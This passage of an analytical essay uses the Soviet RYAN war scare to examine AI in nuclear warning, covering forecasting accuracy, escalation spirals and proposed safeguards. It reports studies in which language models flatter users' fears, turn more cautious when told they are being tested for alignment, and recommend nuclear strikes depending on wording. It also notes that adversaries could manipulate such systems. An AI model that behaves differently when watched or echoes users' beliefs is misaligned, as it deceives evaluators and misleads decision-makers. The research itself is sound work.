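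The test uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. In an earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute put the best models 0.017 points behind superforecasters and expected them to draw level around November 2026, but they did so months earlier. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms, which often call for judgement about one-off events.

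The human score is the weaker part of the comparison. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, and the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that because several AI systems enter every two weeks, one may eventually beat the human score by chance. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the result, but its objection is sound.

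*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, warns that some apparent successes may come from leakage, meaning the model had access to information about the outcome. Leakage is mainly a problem when researchers test models on past events. It is less of a concern for ForecastBench's main ranking, where systems submit forecasts before the outcomes are known.

Good Judgment also objects to the questions themselves, and this objection matters more for nuclear warning. *Not So Fast* points out that the institute's own examples of platform questions include whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. A forecaster can answer that using years of match records. Other ForecastBench questions come from economic data and from a database of armed conflict, where events are also common enough for a forecaster to count past cases.

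The institute's July results have no separate score for rare events, and the Brier score would reveal little about them. If an event has a true chance of *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected penalty for the error is:

extra Brier score = (*q* − *p*)²

Suppose the true chance of an attack is 0.1 per cent and a model estimates 1 per cent. The estimate is ten times too high, but the penalty is only 0.009², or about 0.00008. That is about 1/200 of the gap that once separated the best models from superforecasters. A system could overestimate every remote danger this much and still rank near the top.

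Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues in which models usually revised their forecasts too little when new evidence arrived, and did so inconsistently. Such a model could maintain a false alarm after a reassuring report, or respond slowly when a quiet adversary changed its behaviour.

### Agreement, wording and convincing reasons

A leader who fears an attack may reveal that fear when asking a model whether one is coming. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, cites 2024 work by Sharma and colleagues that found models adjust their answers to what the user believes. One likely cause is that developers train models on people's ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. If the model repeats the leader's fear, the leader could mistake this for independent support, much as KGB headquarters could when officers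 sent it the alarming reports it had asked for.

No one knows how strong this effect would be in a nuclear crisis. Jensen and colleagues came close to measuring it, but all their questions about arms control and acquiring nuclear weapons included a local official's opinion, so they had no answers to the same questions without one for comparison.

The evidence that wording affects models' answers is stronger. Chupilkin asked 20 models how willing they would be, as a national leader, to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing. The factor that appeared to matter most also changed, from the chance of success (for 17 models) to civilian casualties (for 12). A model that seems cautious in an obvious safety test may therefore judge the same facts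 differently in ordinary use.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that language can change whether a model recommends a nuclear launch. In the game, the model advised a country that was already winning and could destroy a rival without nuclear weapons, at no risk of retaliation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. With the prompt kept in English, the rate was 93 per cent when the model was told to reason in English and 37 per cent when it was told to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models showed no such effect, and most of those five recommended a launch almost every time in any language.

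A model can also give different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, changing only the order of the options. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed 43 per cent of the time. In 24 per cent of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Someone who asked only once would see one confident recommendation and wouldn't know that the next run might contradict it.

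Models also give reasons, which can make a weak judgement more persuasive. Shortly before GPT-5.2 launched nuclear strikes in the 20-turn game, Gemini wrote, "A clear-eyed reading says Alpha is bluffing." A reader who did not know the outcome would find this as convincing as many correct assessments.

The reasons a model gives may also leave out what influenced its answer. Chupilkin cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which models' explanations omitted cues that had affected their answers. Explanations can still be a good clue to a model's decision. In Touchent's English test, Claude Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. Touchent could not tell whether the moral language had caused the decision.

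Someone who received a VRYAN score of 45 would at least have had to ask what it meant. A language model can give an estimate, an interpretation and a plausible argument in one reply, and the way the question is phrased may affect all three.

### What games between models can show

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study nuclear crises through wargames, think people have read too much into results like Payne's. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they argue that wargames exist to study human judgement, so games between models provide data only about models. They suggest that the models escalate because strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about compromise or accepting defeat, and because governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. If this is right, a model that learned from those texts may expect real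 leaders to be more aggressive than they are.

Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that the escalation comes from the rules of the games instead. In their own game, two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute avoided war, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the designers gave that country an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson don't claim to have settled the matter, because they ran each version only a few times and let the players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. But their explanation is plausible, because Payne's rules did reward the side that escalated further.

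They still defend studying models in wargames because people and AI systems may increasingly make decisions together. A model's advice, and whether its human partner accepts it, would then matter. This answers part of the objection well. Payne's games are weak evidence of how a president would behave, but they can reveal errors that a model might also make as an adviser, such as relying on an old pattern for too long.

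Few studies compare language models with people. Jensen and colleagues report that a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues found models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The simulation had no nuclear options, and the study compared the players' decisions, not how they read an opponent's intentions. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to their questions, and they leave to future research whether a model's advice changes what people decide.

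Running a model more often cannot fill this gap. League and Dawson compare it to weighing meat with the butcher's thumb on the scale, where a hundred weighings give a precise but wrong figure. In their Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier. A hundred runs would have shown complete agreement about France's intentions, but the model was probably repeating history.

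## How the watched side changes the reading

A government that learns a rival is looking for signs of an attack may hide its forces, put them on alert or try to show that it means no harm. The rival's analysts must then interpret behaviour that they helped to cause. This happened to both superpowers in the early 1980s, and American analysts rarely compared Soviet moves with what their own forces had just done.

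### American probes and planted documents

From February 1981, the United States ran secret probes near Soviet borders. According to Fischer, the planners aimed less to signal American intentions than to keep Soviet commanders uncertain, and they also looked for gaps in Soviet warning systems. Bombers flew over the North Pole until Soviet radars switched on. Squadrons flew straight at Soviet airspace and turned back at the last minute. There might be several flights in one week and then none for several weeks.

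In August and September 1981, a fleet of 83 American, British, Canadian and Norwegian ships passed between Greenland and Scotland without the Soviets detecting it. The crews kept radio silence, jammed radars, sent false radar signals and evaded a satellite that the Soviet Union had launched to find them. Four of the ships then spent nine days near the Kola Peninsula, an important Soviet military area. In the spring of 1983, three US Navy aircraft carrier groups exercised within 720 kilometres of Kamchatka, and navy aircraft practised a bombing run over a Soviet-held island in the Kurils.

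Fischer took most of these details from books by Peter Schweizer, Gregory Vistica and Seymour Hersh. Fred Iklé, a former Pentagon official, told Schweizer that nobody wrote anything down about the probes, so historians have few documents to check. Fischer says the first probes were meant to deter Moscow from using force against the Solidarity movement in Poland. But a Soviet officer who saw only the flights and the ships could reasonably have thought the Americans were rehearsing a surprise attack.

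American-controlled double agents, whom Soviet-bloc services believed to be their own spies, may have encouraged the same conclusion. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board quoted an FBI comment that some of them had passed on material about military programmes and strategies that "could be interpreted to imply" an American intention to strike first. RYAN's planners valued inside documents above all other evidence, so such material could have been more persuasive than signs such as lit windows. However, the board did not describe the documents or show that anyone in Moscow interpreted them this way.

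The double agents were also a source of warning for Washington. As Soviet leaders grew more afraid, the Warsaw Pact services changed what they were trying to find out, and the double agents' handlers could see the change. The board found that nobody had connected this information with the American list of key warning indicators.

Many American officials told the board that they could not match secret American operations with Soviet moves that might have been responses to them. The May 1984 intelligence estimate had acknowledged the same problem, and the board did not make the comparison either. It is therefore plausible but unproven that American probes caused particular Soviet precautions.

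### Soviet precautions that looked like preparations

Meanwhile, Soviet commanders were cutting the time their forces needed to get ready. Before 1980, missile submarines on standby had to be able to launch within four hours of an order. By October 1980 they could do it in three hours, and sometime between 1982 and 1985, in 20 minutes. From May 1981, submarines under repair had to be ready in 48 hours instead of eight days. In 1983 the army gave its tactical missile brigades eight hours to reach full readiness, which had taken a day or more in the late 1970s.

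The board saw these measures as protection against a surprise attack, but a country that planned to strike first would want them too. A submarine that can launch in 20 minutes is harder to destroy in port and gives its target less warning. In the spring of 1984 the Soviet navy sent about 23 ballistic missile submarines to sea in an exercise, the largest such dispersal detected until then. This made them safer and put them in a better position to attack.

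Secrecy made the precautions harder to interpret. During Able Archer 83, Soviet commanders tried to hide many of their readiness steps from the Americans. The board suggested that the forces may have been preparing a surprise pre-emptive attack, or may have wanted a minimum ability to retaliate without provoking the attack they feared. A defender who hides his precautions for the second reason will look like an attacker if his rival discovers them. In 1984 somebody leaked the CIA's list of Soviet measures to the *Washington Times*, which reported it as "Russia at high level of battle readiness".

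American training could be just as ambiguous. During Able Archer, some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Loading nuclear bombs was one of the signs in the KGB's catalogue that seemed to have few peaceful explanations, but an observer outside the fence could not have told a dummy from a real bomb.

### The security dilemma and the spiral

Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) traces it to the lack of a world authority that could enforce agreements. Without one, a state that wants only to be safe must arm itself, and the weapons that protect it can usually also threaten others. Its neighbours respond by arming, and the first state then sees them as hostile. All of them may end up less safe, even though none wanted to attack.

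Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, had described the resulting spiral decades earlier. Jervis (1976) argued that states tend to assume the worst of one another, and that their leaders form rigid ideas of both their own intentions and their rival's. Each counter-step then seems to confirm what the other side already believed. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, was so certain of his own side's intentions that he found it hard to believe the Soviets could fear an American nuclear strike, an idea he knew to be preposterous.

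The dispute over missiles in Europe followed this pattern, and each government could describe its latest move as a reply to the other's. After the Soviet Union deployed SS-20 missiles facing Western Europe, NATO decided to answer with Pershing II and cruise missiles. The board suggests that the Soviets may have seen this as another step towards an American first-strike capability. They prepared to put new nuclear missiles in Czechoslovakia and East Germany, and in late 1984 they began sending bombers on patrol over the Arctic.

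In the course notes *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera points out that spirals have different causes and therefore need different remedies. Some arise from a mistake, as when a state threatens a rival because it wrongly expects the rival to give way, or harms the rival's interests without understanding them. Others arise without any mistake, when each state knows that its precautions frighten its rival but sees no other way to be safe.

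Outside observers also find it hard to tell whether a spiral is under way, because fear and ambition can produce the same behaviour. Jervis argues that behaviour alone rarely settles the matter and that scholars need to look in the archives. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls realising that Jervis did not think the security dilemma had caused the Cold War, a conclusion that surprised some admirers. A spiral may still explain part of the tension of 1981 to 1984, but the two governments also had real conflicts that better understanding would not have removed.

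### Two sides that alarm each other

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, described the way such fears might compound as a "multiplier" effect. A much simpler model than his shows how a multiplier works. Suppose that each side has 10 points of alarm for reasons of its own, such as the memory of 1941. It then adds a share, *g*, of the other side's alarm, because a frightened rival takes precautions that look threatening:

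alarm = 10 + *g* × rival's alarm

If *g* is 0.5, both sides go from 10 to 15, then to 17.5, and gradually approach 20. When the two sides are alike and *g* is below 1, the level at which alarm settles is:

settled alarm = 10 ÷ (1 − *g*)

| Rounds of reaction | *g* = 0.5 | *g* = 0.9 | *g* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 19 | 21 |
| 5 | 20 | 47 | 77 |
| 10 | 20 | 69 | 185 |
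| 20 | 20 | 89 | 640 |
| Final level | 20 | 100 | No limit |

When *g* is exactly 1, alarm rises by 10 points every round and never settles. Real alarm can't grow for ever, because eventually one side backs down or starts a war. The points are arbitrary, and nobody has measured *g* for any two countries.

A small provocation raises alarm on both sides much more when *g* is high. Suppose that one side's naval probes permanently add 5 points to the target's own alarm. If *g* is 0.5, the target's total rises by about 7 points and the sender's by about 3. If *g* is 0.9, the totals rise by about 26 and 24, so the sender has raised its own alarm almost as much as the target's.

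One calm side can stop the spiral, because alarm settles as long as the product of the two sides' values of *g* is less than 1. If a very nervous country had a *g* of 1.5, its alarm would still settle at 100 if its rival's *g* were 0.5, and at 25 if the rival did not react at all. Perroots's advice during Able Archer had this effect, because American forces did not add a new alarm for the Soviets to react to.

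### Automated warning on both sides

There is little public evidence that two nuclear rivals already use automated systems to look for each other's plans to attack. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has concentrated on using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, while nuclear uses take "a back seat". The Pentagon has used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. What follows is therefore reasoning about how such systems might behave.

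Automation could raise *g* by detecting more unusual activity. In 1983 American analysts did not at first recognise that the halt in Soviet flying was abnormal, because it fell over a Soviet holiday. Missing its significance was a weakness, but it also kept them from reacting. A system that monitored every airfield might have flagged the halt as unusual on the first day, and if the system could not also explain it, American commanders might have armed their own aircraft.

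Better surveillance also makes the watched side more vulnerable. In discussing intelligence operations generally, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI could make it much easier to find nuclear warheads, missiles and submarines. A country that believes its rival can find its weapons has a reason to react earlier to any sign of danger, since it may lose them if it waits.

But a system that was good at recognising exercises would lower *g*, because each side would react less to harmless events. Schelling suggests in *The strategy of conflict* that more money and ingenuity can reduce both false alarms and misses, and AI might be such an improvement. The benefit would disappear if governments used the better system to justify reacting to weaker signs.

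Speed is a separate problem. In the model with a *g* of 0.9, alarm takes 21 rounds to pass 90. If analysts and ministers need a week for each round, this takes about five months, which leaves time for a telephone call or a summit. If two automated systems each respond within a minute, alarm passes 90 in 21 minutes. The final level is the same, but people have far less time to find out why alarm is rising.

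Past crises often left people time to check warnings. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a count of 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984, almost three a week. Somebody had to assess each one before ruling it out. These were tactical warnings, so the count doesn't measure how often a system that infers intent would be wrong. But if each side's forces had automatically reacted to the other's alarms, each false alarm would have been a chance for a mistaken response.

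A model can recognise an escalation spiral and still fail to avoid it. Payne found that Claude Sonnet 4 readily recognised such spirals in his simulated crises, and he quotes its warning that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a planned first strike. Yet Claude reached the nuclear levels of escalation in more of its games than either of the other models.

### Deceiving a system that learns

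An adversary who knows that a warning system exists can try to deceive it by hiding real preparations, staging false ones or corrupting the data from which the system learns. The fleet of 1981 hid its preparations by keeping radio silence and used false radar signals to mislead its opponent.

A quiet month is less reassuring if an attacker might be hiding the signs. Suppose that a sign appears in 80 per cent of months with real preparations and 5 per cent of ordinary months. If it does not appear, the odds of an attack fall to about a fifth of what they were. If an attacker can hide the sign half the time, the odds fall only to about two-thirds, although the analysts have seen the same thing. A very suspicious service may go further and treat normality as a sign of attack, as the East Germans did when they proposed watching for Western agencies trying to keep to their usual routine.

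Machine learning adds another weakness, because a rival produces much of the behaviour from which the system learns what is normal. *Against racing to AGI* cites a 2018 study by Geist and Lohn, who thought that adversaries could influence an AI and so subvert the decisions that depend on it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points to extensive evidence that clever manipulation works on leading AI systems, and warns that officials who overlook such limits may rely too much on those systems in a crisis. Neither work describes anyone deceiving a nuclear warning system this way.

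Fear of deception can also lead analysts to reject true information. Some American officials argued that the war scare was a Soviet deception, and that Moscow had wanted the West to see its secret instructions to residencies. American intelligence analysts rejected this idea in a July 1985 estimate. They strongly doubted that Moscow had meant the documents to reach Western intelligence. They also thought it unlikely that Moscow had relied on people to pass on secret messages by word of mouth, because it could not have controlled when they spoke or what they said. Gordievsky, who had supplied the instructions, later met a senior American expert who still thought the whole operation was a deception.

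### Whether better reading could calm a crisis

A warning system can also show that no attack is being prepared. Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* that the security dilemma is less severe when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. If AI could reliably distinguish an exercise from a mobilisation, each side could protect itself without frightening the other. Kempkey and colleagues believe AI tools for early warning and communication could offset or even reverse the pressures that make crises harder to control, if governments introduced them in time. They cite no test of such tools and still think AI is, on balance, somewhat likely to make crises harder to calm.

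Schelling (2005) argues in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* that a country can cooperate with its enemies to prevent surprise attacks without giving up a strong military policy. A country may be safer if its enemy can see that it is not about to attack.

RYAN provides some evidence for this view. The board thought Soviet leaders may have reconsidered their fears in autumn 1984 partly because the expected attack had not come and, it presumed, RYAN had found no concrete signs of one. But it listed several other possible reasons, including economic trouble, the failure to stop the new American missiles and the growing likelihood of Reagan's re-election. Ogarkov, one of the most suspicious Soviet commanders, had also lost his post. No document shows that reassuring RYAN reports changed a leader's mind.

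Reading the other side's intentions accurately would help most with the spirals that Van Evera attributes to mistakes. It would help much less where each side already understands that the other is frightened but still feels unable to disarm. Jervis adds that conciliation is dangerous if the other side is aggressive, and that a suspicious government may mistake a friendly gesture for a trick.

A promising use of AI would be to compare the other side's military actions with one's own, which American analysts never did in 1984. A system with data on both sides' operations could show that a Soviet alert had followed an American exercise, and commanders might then see the alert as a reaction. But the system would need records of its own side's most secret operations. If Iklé was right that nobody wrote anything down about the probes, the Soviet reactions to them would have appeared unprovoked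 in any computer analysis.

Some people who worked on RYAN thought less watching would make both sides safer. In January 1985 the acting head of the KGB's London residency tried to discuss the programme with a senior friend in Moscow, who answered with what the board calls "a strong Russian expletive". His officers reportedly welcomed RYAN's decline because it reduced the chance that Moscow would misread American actions.

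## Lessons drawn from RYAN and the safeguards proposed

Steve Blank, an American technology entrepreneur, wants the Pentagon to remember RYAN as it adds AI to most of its work. In *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War*, Blank (2021) argues that the superpowers came close to an accidental war largely because the Soviet Union relied on a program that based its predictions on false assumptions.

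His history treats the VRYAN model and the RYAN search as one program that weighed 40,000 factors, including 292 indicators reported by spies. In the record, the 40,000 elements belong to the model, and the figure of 292 comes from a 1986 East German report on the search. He writes that the score had fallen to 45 by 1983, but the only score in the PFIAB report is for 1984. He also claims that by November 1983 Soviet leaders were convinced an American first strike was probable, which goes well beyond the evidence about Able Archer.

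Some of his lessons still hold after these corrections. He is right that the beliefs of the people who build a program shape its results, and the KGB's premise about a superior United States is a clear example. He is also right that a model of an adversary is limited by how well its builders understand the adversary's leaders. His claim that RYAN amplified Soviet paranoia is plausible but unproven, since nobody has shown that a report or a score changed a leader's mind. His statement that RYAN attempted to "automate military policy" is misleading, because people judged the signs and the board found no link between the model and Soviet war plans.

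Blank takes some comfort from five principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Traceability would have let an outsider inspect every weight in VRYAN, but it would not have tested the premise that the United States might attack if it were superior.

### The debate about AI in 2026

Most of the writers who discussed AI and nuclear decisions in 2026 do not base their main arguments on RYAN. They include Matthew Calabria, Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin, Rana Agahi, and Paul Scharre and Michael Depp. Robert Peters never mentions it. Petrov's false alarm is a more familiar example, and *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) concludes from it that people need time to check an alert before they act. That is good advice for tactical warning, but RYAN ran for years, and its officers had plenty of time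 to check possible warning signs such as blood drives.

*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*) comes closest to the problem that RYAN raises. Slovic and Lin argue that AI could help cause a nuclear war without launching or recommending anything, because it can shape the information that reaches leaders. Even accurate information can mislead. In their example, an AI system correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official suspects preparations for an attack.

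In one survey, nearly 3,000 American adults considered an imaginary, winnable ground war with Iran. Support for a nuclear strike was 31.6 per cent among people offered one that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 27.6 per cent among those offered one that would kill 2 million. When people later saw both strikes side by side, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent. The casualty figures had not changed, so the answers depended partly on which options people saw together. However, the respondents were not leaders, and they were choosing a strike, not judging an enemy's intentions.

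Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, fears that AI will make leaders overconfident. In a crisis, leaders might overestimate how easily they could destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, and strike first. Calabria adds that a more capable system might make fewer routine errors but mislead people more convincingly. VRYAN carried a different risk, since a low score would make leaders feel weak. The two risks could reinforce each other, because a government that feels able to disarm its rival gives the rival a better reason to fear an attack.

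*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) is mainly about tactical warning. One example is software that the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. Agahi doubts that AI would understand the political and military context well enough to judge whether a launch is a real threat. Strategic warning depends even more on that context, because there is no launch to detect.

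Scharre and Depp think nuclear uses of AI are a low priority at the Pentagon, and they add that work continues on protecting nuclear command networks from cyber attack.

Peters (2026) makes the clearest case for using AI to infer an adversary's intentions, in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*. Peters, who works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, wants people to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but he thinks the Pentagon should use AI to estimate how an enemy would respond to American attacks. In his hypothetical example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20 per cent chance of no response, a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear attack on the base in Guam and a 2 per cent chance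 of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these figures as one input among several.

Peters argues that if AI can predict such reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. That is reasonable, but he also describes these situations as "largely unprecedented". Without precedents, nobody can check whether an estimate of 10 per cent should have been 1 per cent. His model would also have to assume China's objectives, so it would depend on a premise much as VRYAN did.

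*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, describes a more modest approach. It proposes running a language model through imagined crises hundreds of times to explore how they might escalate, and expressly not to predict what will happen. Nazir and Imtiaz worry that people will treat the results as predictions anyway. They argue that if a pre-emptive strike comes out best in six of ten simulations, planners will carry that number into a real crisis. They give no example of this happening, but the KGB's thresholds of 40, 60 and 70 show how easily experts' opinions can come to look like measurements.

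### Comparative risk assessment

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board objected more to the method of the 1984 American estimates than to their conclusions. It thought that analysts who commit to a single answer tend to expect the future to be like the present and to assume that their adversaries think as they do. It proposed "comparative risk assessment", in which analysts weigh every major interpretation by both its probability and the harm of wrongly rejecting it. The board considered rough odds such as "two to one" sufficient.

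The board suggested three interpretations of Soviet behaviour in 1984. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Interpretation | Probability | Harm of wrongly rejecting it | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow was using propaganda and deception to slow the American military build-up | 60% | 2 | 1.2 |
| Soviet factions were exaggerating the threat for reasons of their own | 25% | 4 | 1.0 |
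| Soviet leaders really feared an American first strike | 15% | 100 | 15.0 |

Real Soviet fear is the least likely interpretation here, but it accounts for most of the expected harm. The board reasoned that wrongly believing the Soviets were afraid would have done little to make war more likely, whereas wrongly dismissing their fear might have led Washington to hold provocative exercises or move forces in ways that set off Soviet warnings.

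The same method could have made matters worse if it had been used carelessly in Moscow. A Soviet analyst who considered only the harm of wrongly rejecting an American attack would have seen strong reason for alarm. Many Soviet leaders had drawn a similar lesson from 1941. The analyst must also consider the harm of wrongly rejecting the harmless interpretation. If we again assume that a surprise attack would do 100 units of harm, and that a war begun by striking first would do 80, then a 1 per cent chance of attack gives an expected harm of 1 unit for wrongly rejecting the attack and about 79 for wrongly rejecting the harmless interpretation and striking first.

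One drawback of listing several explanations is that leaders no longer get a simple answer. The board did not want bland assessments that hid what analysts thought, and it believed that leaders would get better estimates only if they insisted on them. The method also fails if the true explanation is missing from the list. Slovic and Lin's survey suggests that adding an explanation might also change how people judge the others.

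### Looking for evidence against an attack

RYAN's officers had a long list of signs that an attack was coming, but no comparable list of signs that none was coming. Headquarters could have asked them which of the steps needed before a real attack NATO had not yet taken. Rupp's reports from NATO headquarters provided evidence of this kind, but most residencies had no such agent.

American analysts had a similar weakness. In December 1983, a panel of senior reviewers told the director of the CIA that analysts often kept their early judgments after new evidence should have changed them. The panel recommended that every estimate list the future developments that would alter its conclusions, and the President's board endorsed this. Analysts who write down in advance what would make an attack seem less likely will find it harder to dismiss that evidence when it appears.

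This takes officers' time, and its results are never conclusive, because a careful attacker would hide its preparations. AI adds the difficulty that peacetime data differ from crisis data, which Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies as a key challenge. A system trained only on data from quiet months might classify any frightened government as a likely attacker. Developers can partly correct this by also training the system on records of the many crises that ended peacefully.

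### Tracing each sign to its source

In March 1984 the KGB's London residency sent a cable about a newspaper story and marked it "of strategic importance", a label it had not used for more than three years. That month a junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report on cruise missiles. Headquarters praised the residency's March reporting and found an item about a local blood-donor campaign especially interesting. KGB officers abroad customarily did not name specific sources, so readers in Moscow could easily have mistaken public news for confirmation from secret sources.

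A simple safeguard would be to give each original source a code and attach it to every report that relies on that source. An analyst could then see that two reports came from one broadcast, or from one agent, without learning the agent's name. The codes would still carry some risk, because a traitor who saw many reports with the same code might work out who the agent was. Gordievsky, for example, was passing KGB documents to Britain.

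AI makes source labels more important. According to Agahi, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. If such a system returned only a summary, officials could not tell how many independent sources supported it. Agahi warns against relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them, and cites a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people. That was an error in choosing a target, not in judging an adversary's intentions, but poor checking could cause either.

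### Asking outsiders to test the premise

Even well-sourced reports would not have corrected the KGB's belief that a superior United States might attack. A separate team could have asked what evidence supported this belief and what would count against it. But a team from the same headquarters would probably have shared it, because many specialists who doubted Andropov's other views accepted this one. The team would have needed outsiders, and protection from superiors who disliked its findings. Tsygichko, by his own account, was ordered to change his conclusions or retire, and he had to defy that order.

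In Washington, too, dissenters had little influence. The national intelligence officer for warning objected to the draft estimate of August 1984 but had no right to comment in it, so he sent its author a memorandum. Warning staff often came from the military on two-year postings, which did not always help their careers. They often lost disagreements with regional specialists.

The board nevertheless opposed "competitive analyses", in which rival institutions argue for different answers, because it feared that an estimate would become a contest in advocacy. A team that tests one important assumption could avoid this, as long as its task is to find weaknesses rather than win the argument.

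In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nuclear security organisation, proposes that fail-safe reviews cover AI. These reviews are independent, periodic examinations of how well nuclear systems prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Reviewers would have to examine intelligence software, as well as weapons and communications, to catch an error like VRYAN's.

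A second language model is a poor substitute for an outside team if it was trained on much the same texts. An official can run an easier and more useful test by asking the first model again without the alarming premise, and then asking about peaceful intentions as well as hostile ones. If the estimate changes sharply, the wording or the premise influenced it more than the evidence did.

### Keeping scores separate from military readiness

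The most alarming claim about VRYAN is that a score below 40 would have led to a Soviet attack within weeks. There is little evidence for it, but governments can still guard against such an outcome by forbidding changes to the readiness of their forces based on a score alone. A named commander would have to examine the evidence and order any change.

Two proposals from 2026 would build this restraint into the technology. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* suggests talks on automated "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. Nazir and Imtiaz favour "default-to-delay" systems, which would slow down when they received unusual data instead of raising the alarm faster.

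Delay does much less harm in strategic warning than in tactical warning. In February 1983 the KGB expected at least a week between a preliminary NATO decision and an attack, so a day of checking would have used at most a seventh of that time. Two minutes of checking would have used a quarter of the eight minutes' warning that the Soviets expected of a Pershing II attack. If the warning was true, forces would also remain vulnerable during the delay.

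A ban on automatic links does not stop a leader from simply doing what the system suggests. The Arms Control Association points to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement. Other countries also cannot easily check that a ban exists. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) says international limits on AI would be hard to verify and recommends that countries also limit themselves. Such self-imposed limits can protect a country from its own software's mistakes, but they do little to reassure a rival that cannot verify them.

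### Notice of exercises and direct lines

If NATO had told Moscow in advance that Able Archer 83 would use new message formats, Soviet listeners would have had a harmless explanation for them. The President's board recommended that the United States review how it managed exercises and collected intelligence. The board had heard that American commanders had much freedom in how they exercised their forces, and that some used that freedom more aggressively than others.

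Advance notice of an exercise reveals procedures that armies prefer to keep secret. It is also weak evidence of peaceful intent by itself, since an attacker could announce an exercise as cover. Warsaw Pact intelligence already knew that Able Archer was coming, and Soviet air units armed their aircraft anyway. Notice would therefore be more useful if it described whatever was likely to look unusual in that year's exercise.

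Direct lines between capitals let a government ask about a worrying sign before it reacts. They cost little, but they work only if the other side is willing to answer. In 1984 President Reagan sent a personal emissary to Moscow with a message for Chernenko, and the Kremlin would not receive him. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the two leaders did communicate. As Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* recounts, almost all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on Soviet positions in Cuba. He chose a naval quarantine and private diplomacy with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who withdrew the missiles.

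A government that asks another government about an alert may reveal how it learned of the alert, and the other government may lie. Talks before a crisis could make such answers easier to judge, and Chatham House suggests that all nuclear-armed states should discuss how they see the role of AI.

### What the pledges of human control cover

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists statements by seven nuclear-armed states that people will keep control of nuclear weapons, but none by Israel or North Korea.

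| State | Wording | Mentions informing the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use (May 2026) | Yes |
| United Kingdom and France | Human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions (2022, with the United States) | Yes |
| Pakistan | Endorsed an international document with the same phrase (2024) | Yes |
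| China | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" (2024, with the United States) | No |
| Russia | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (2026) | No |
| India | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" (February 2026) | No |

These are statements of policy, not treaties. The US Congress put a narrower version into law for the 2025 fiscal year. The law requires "positive human actions in execution of decisions" by the president and leaves out the word "informing".

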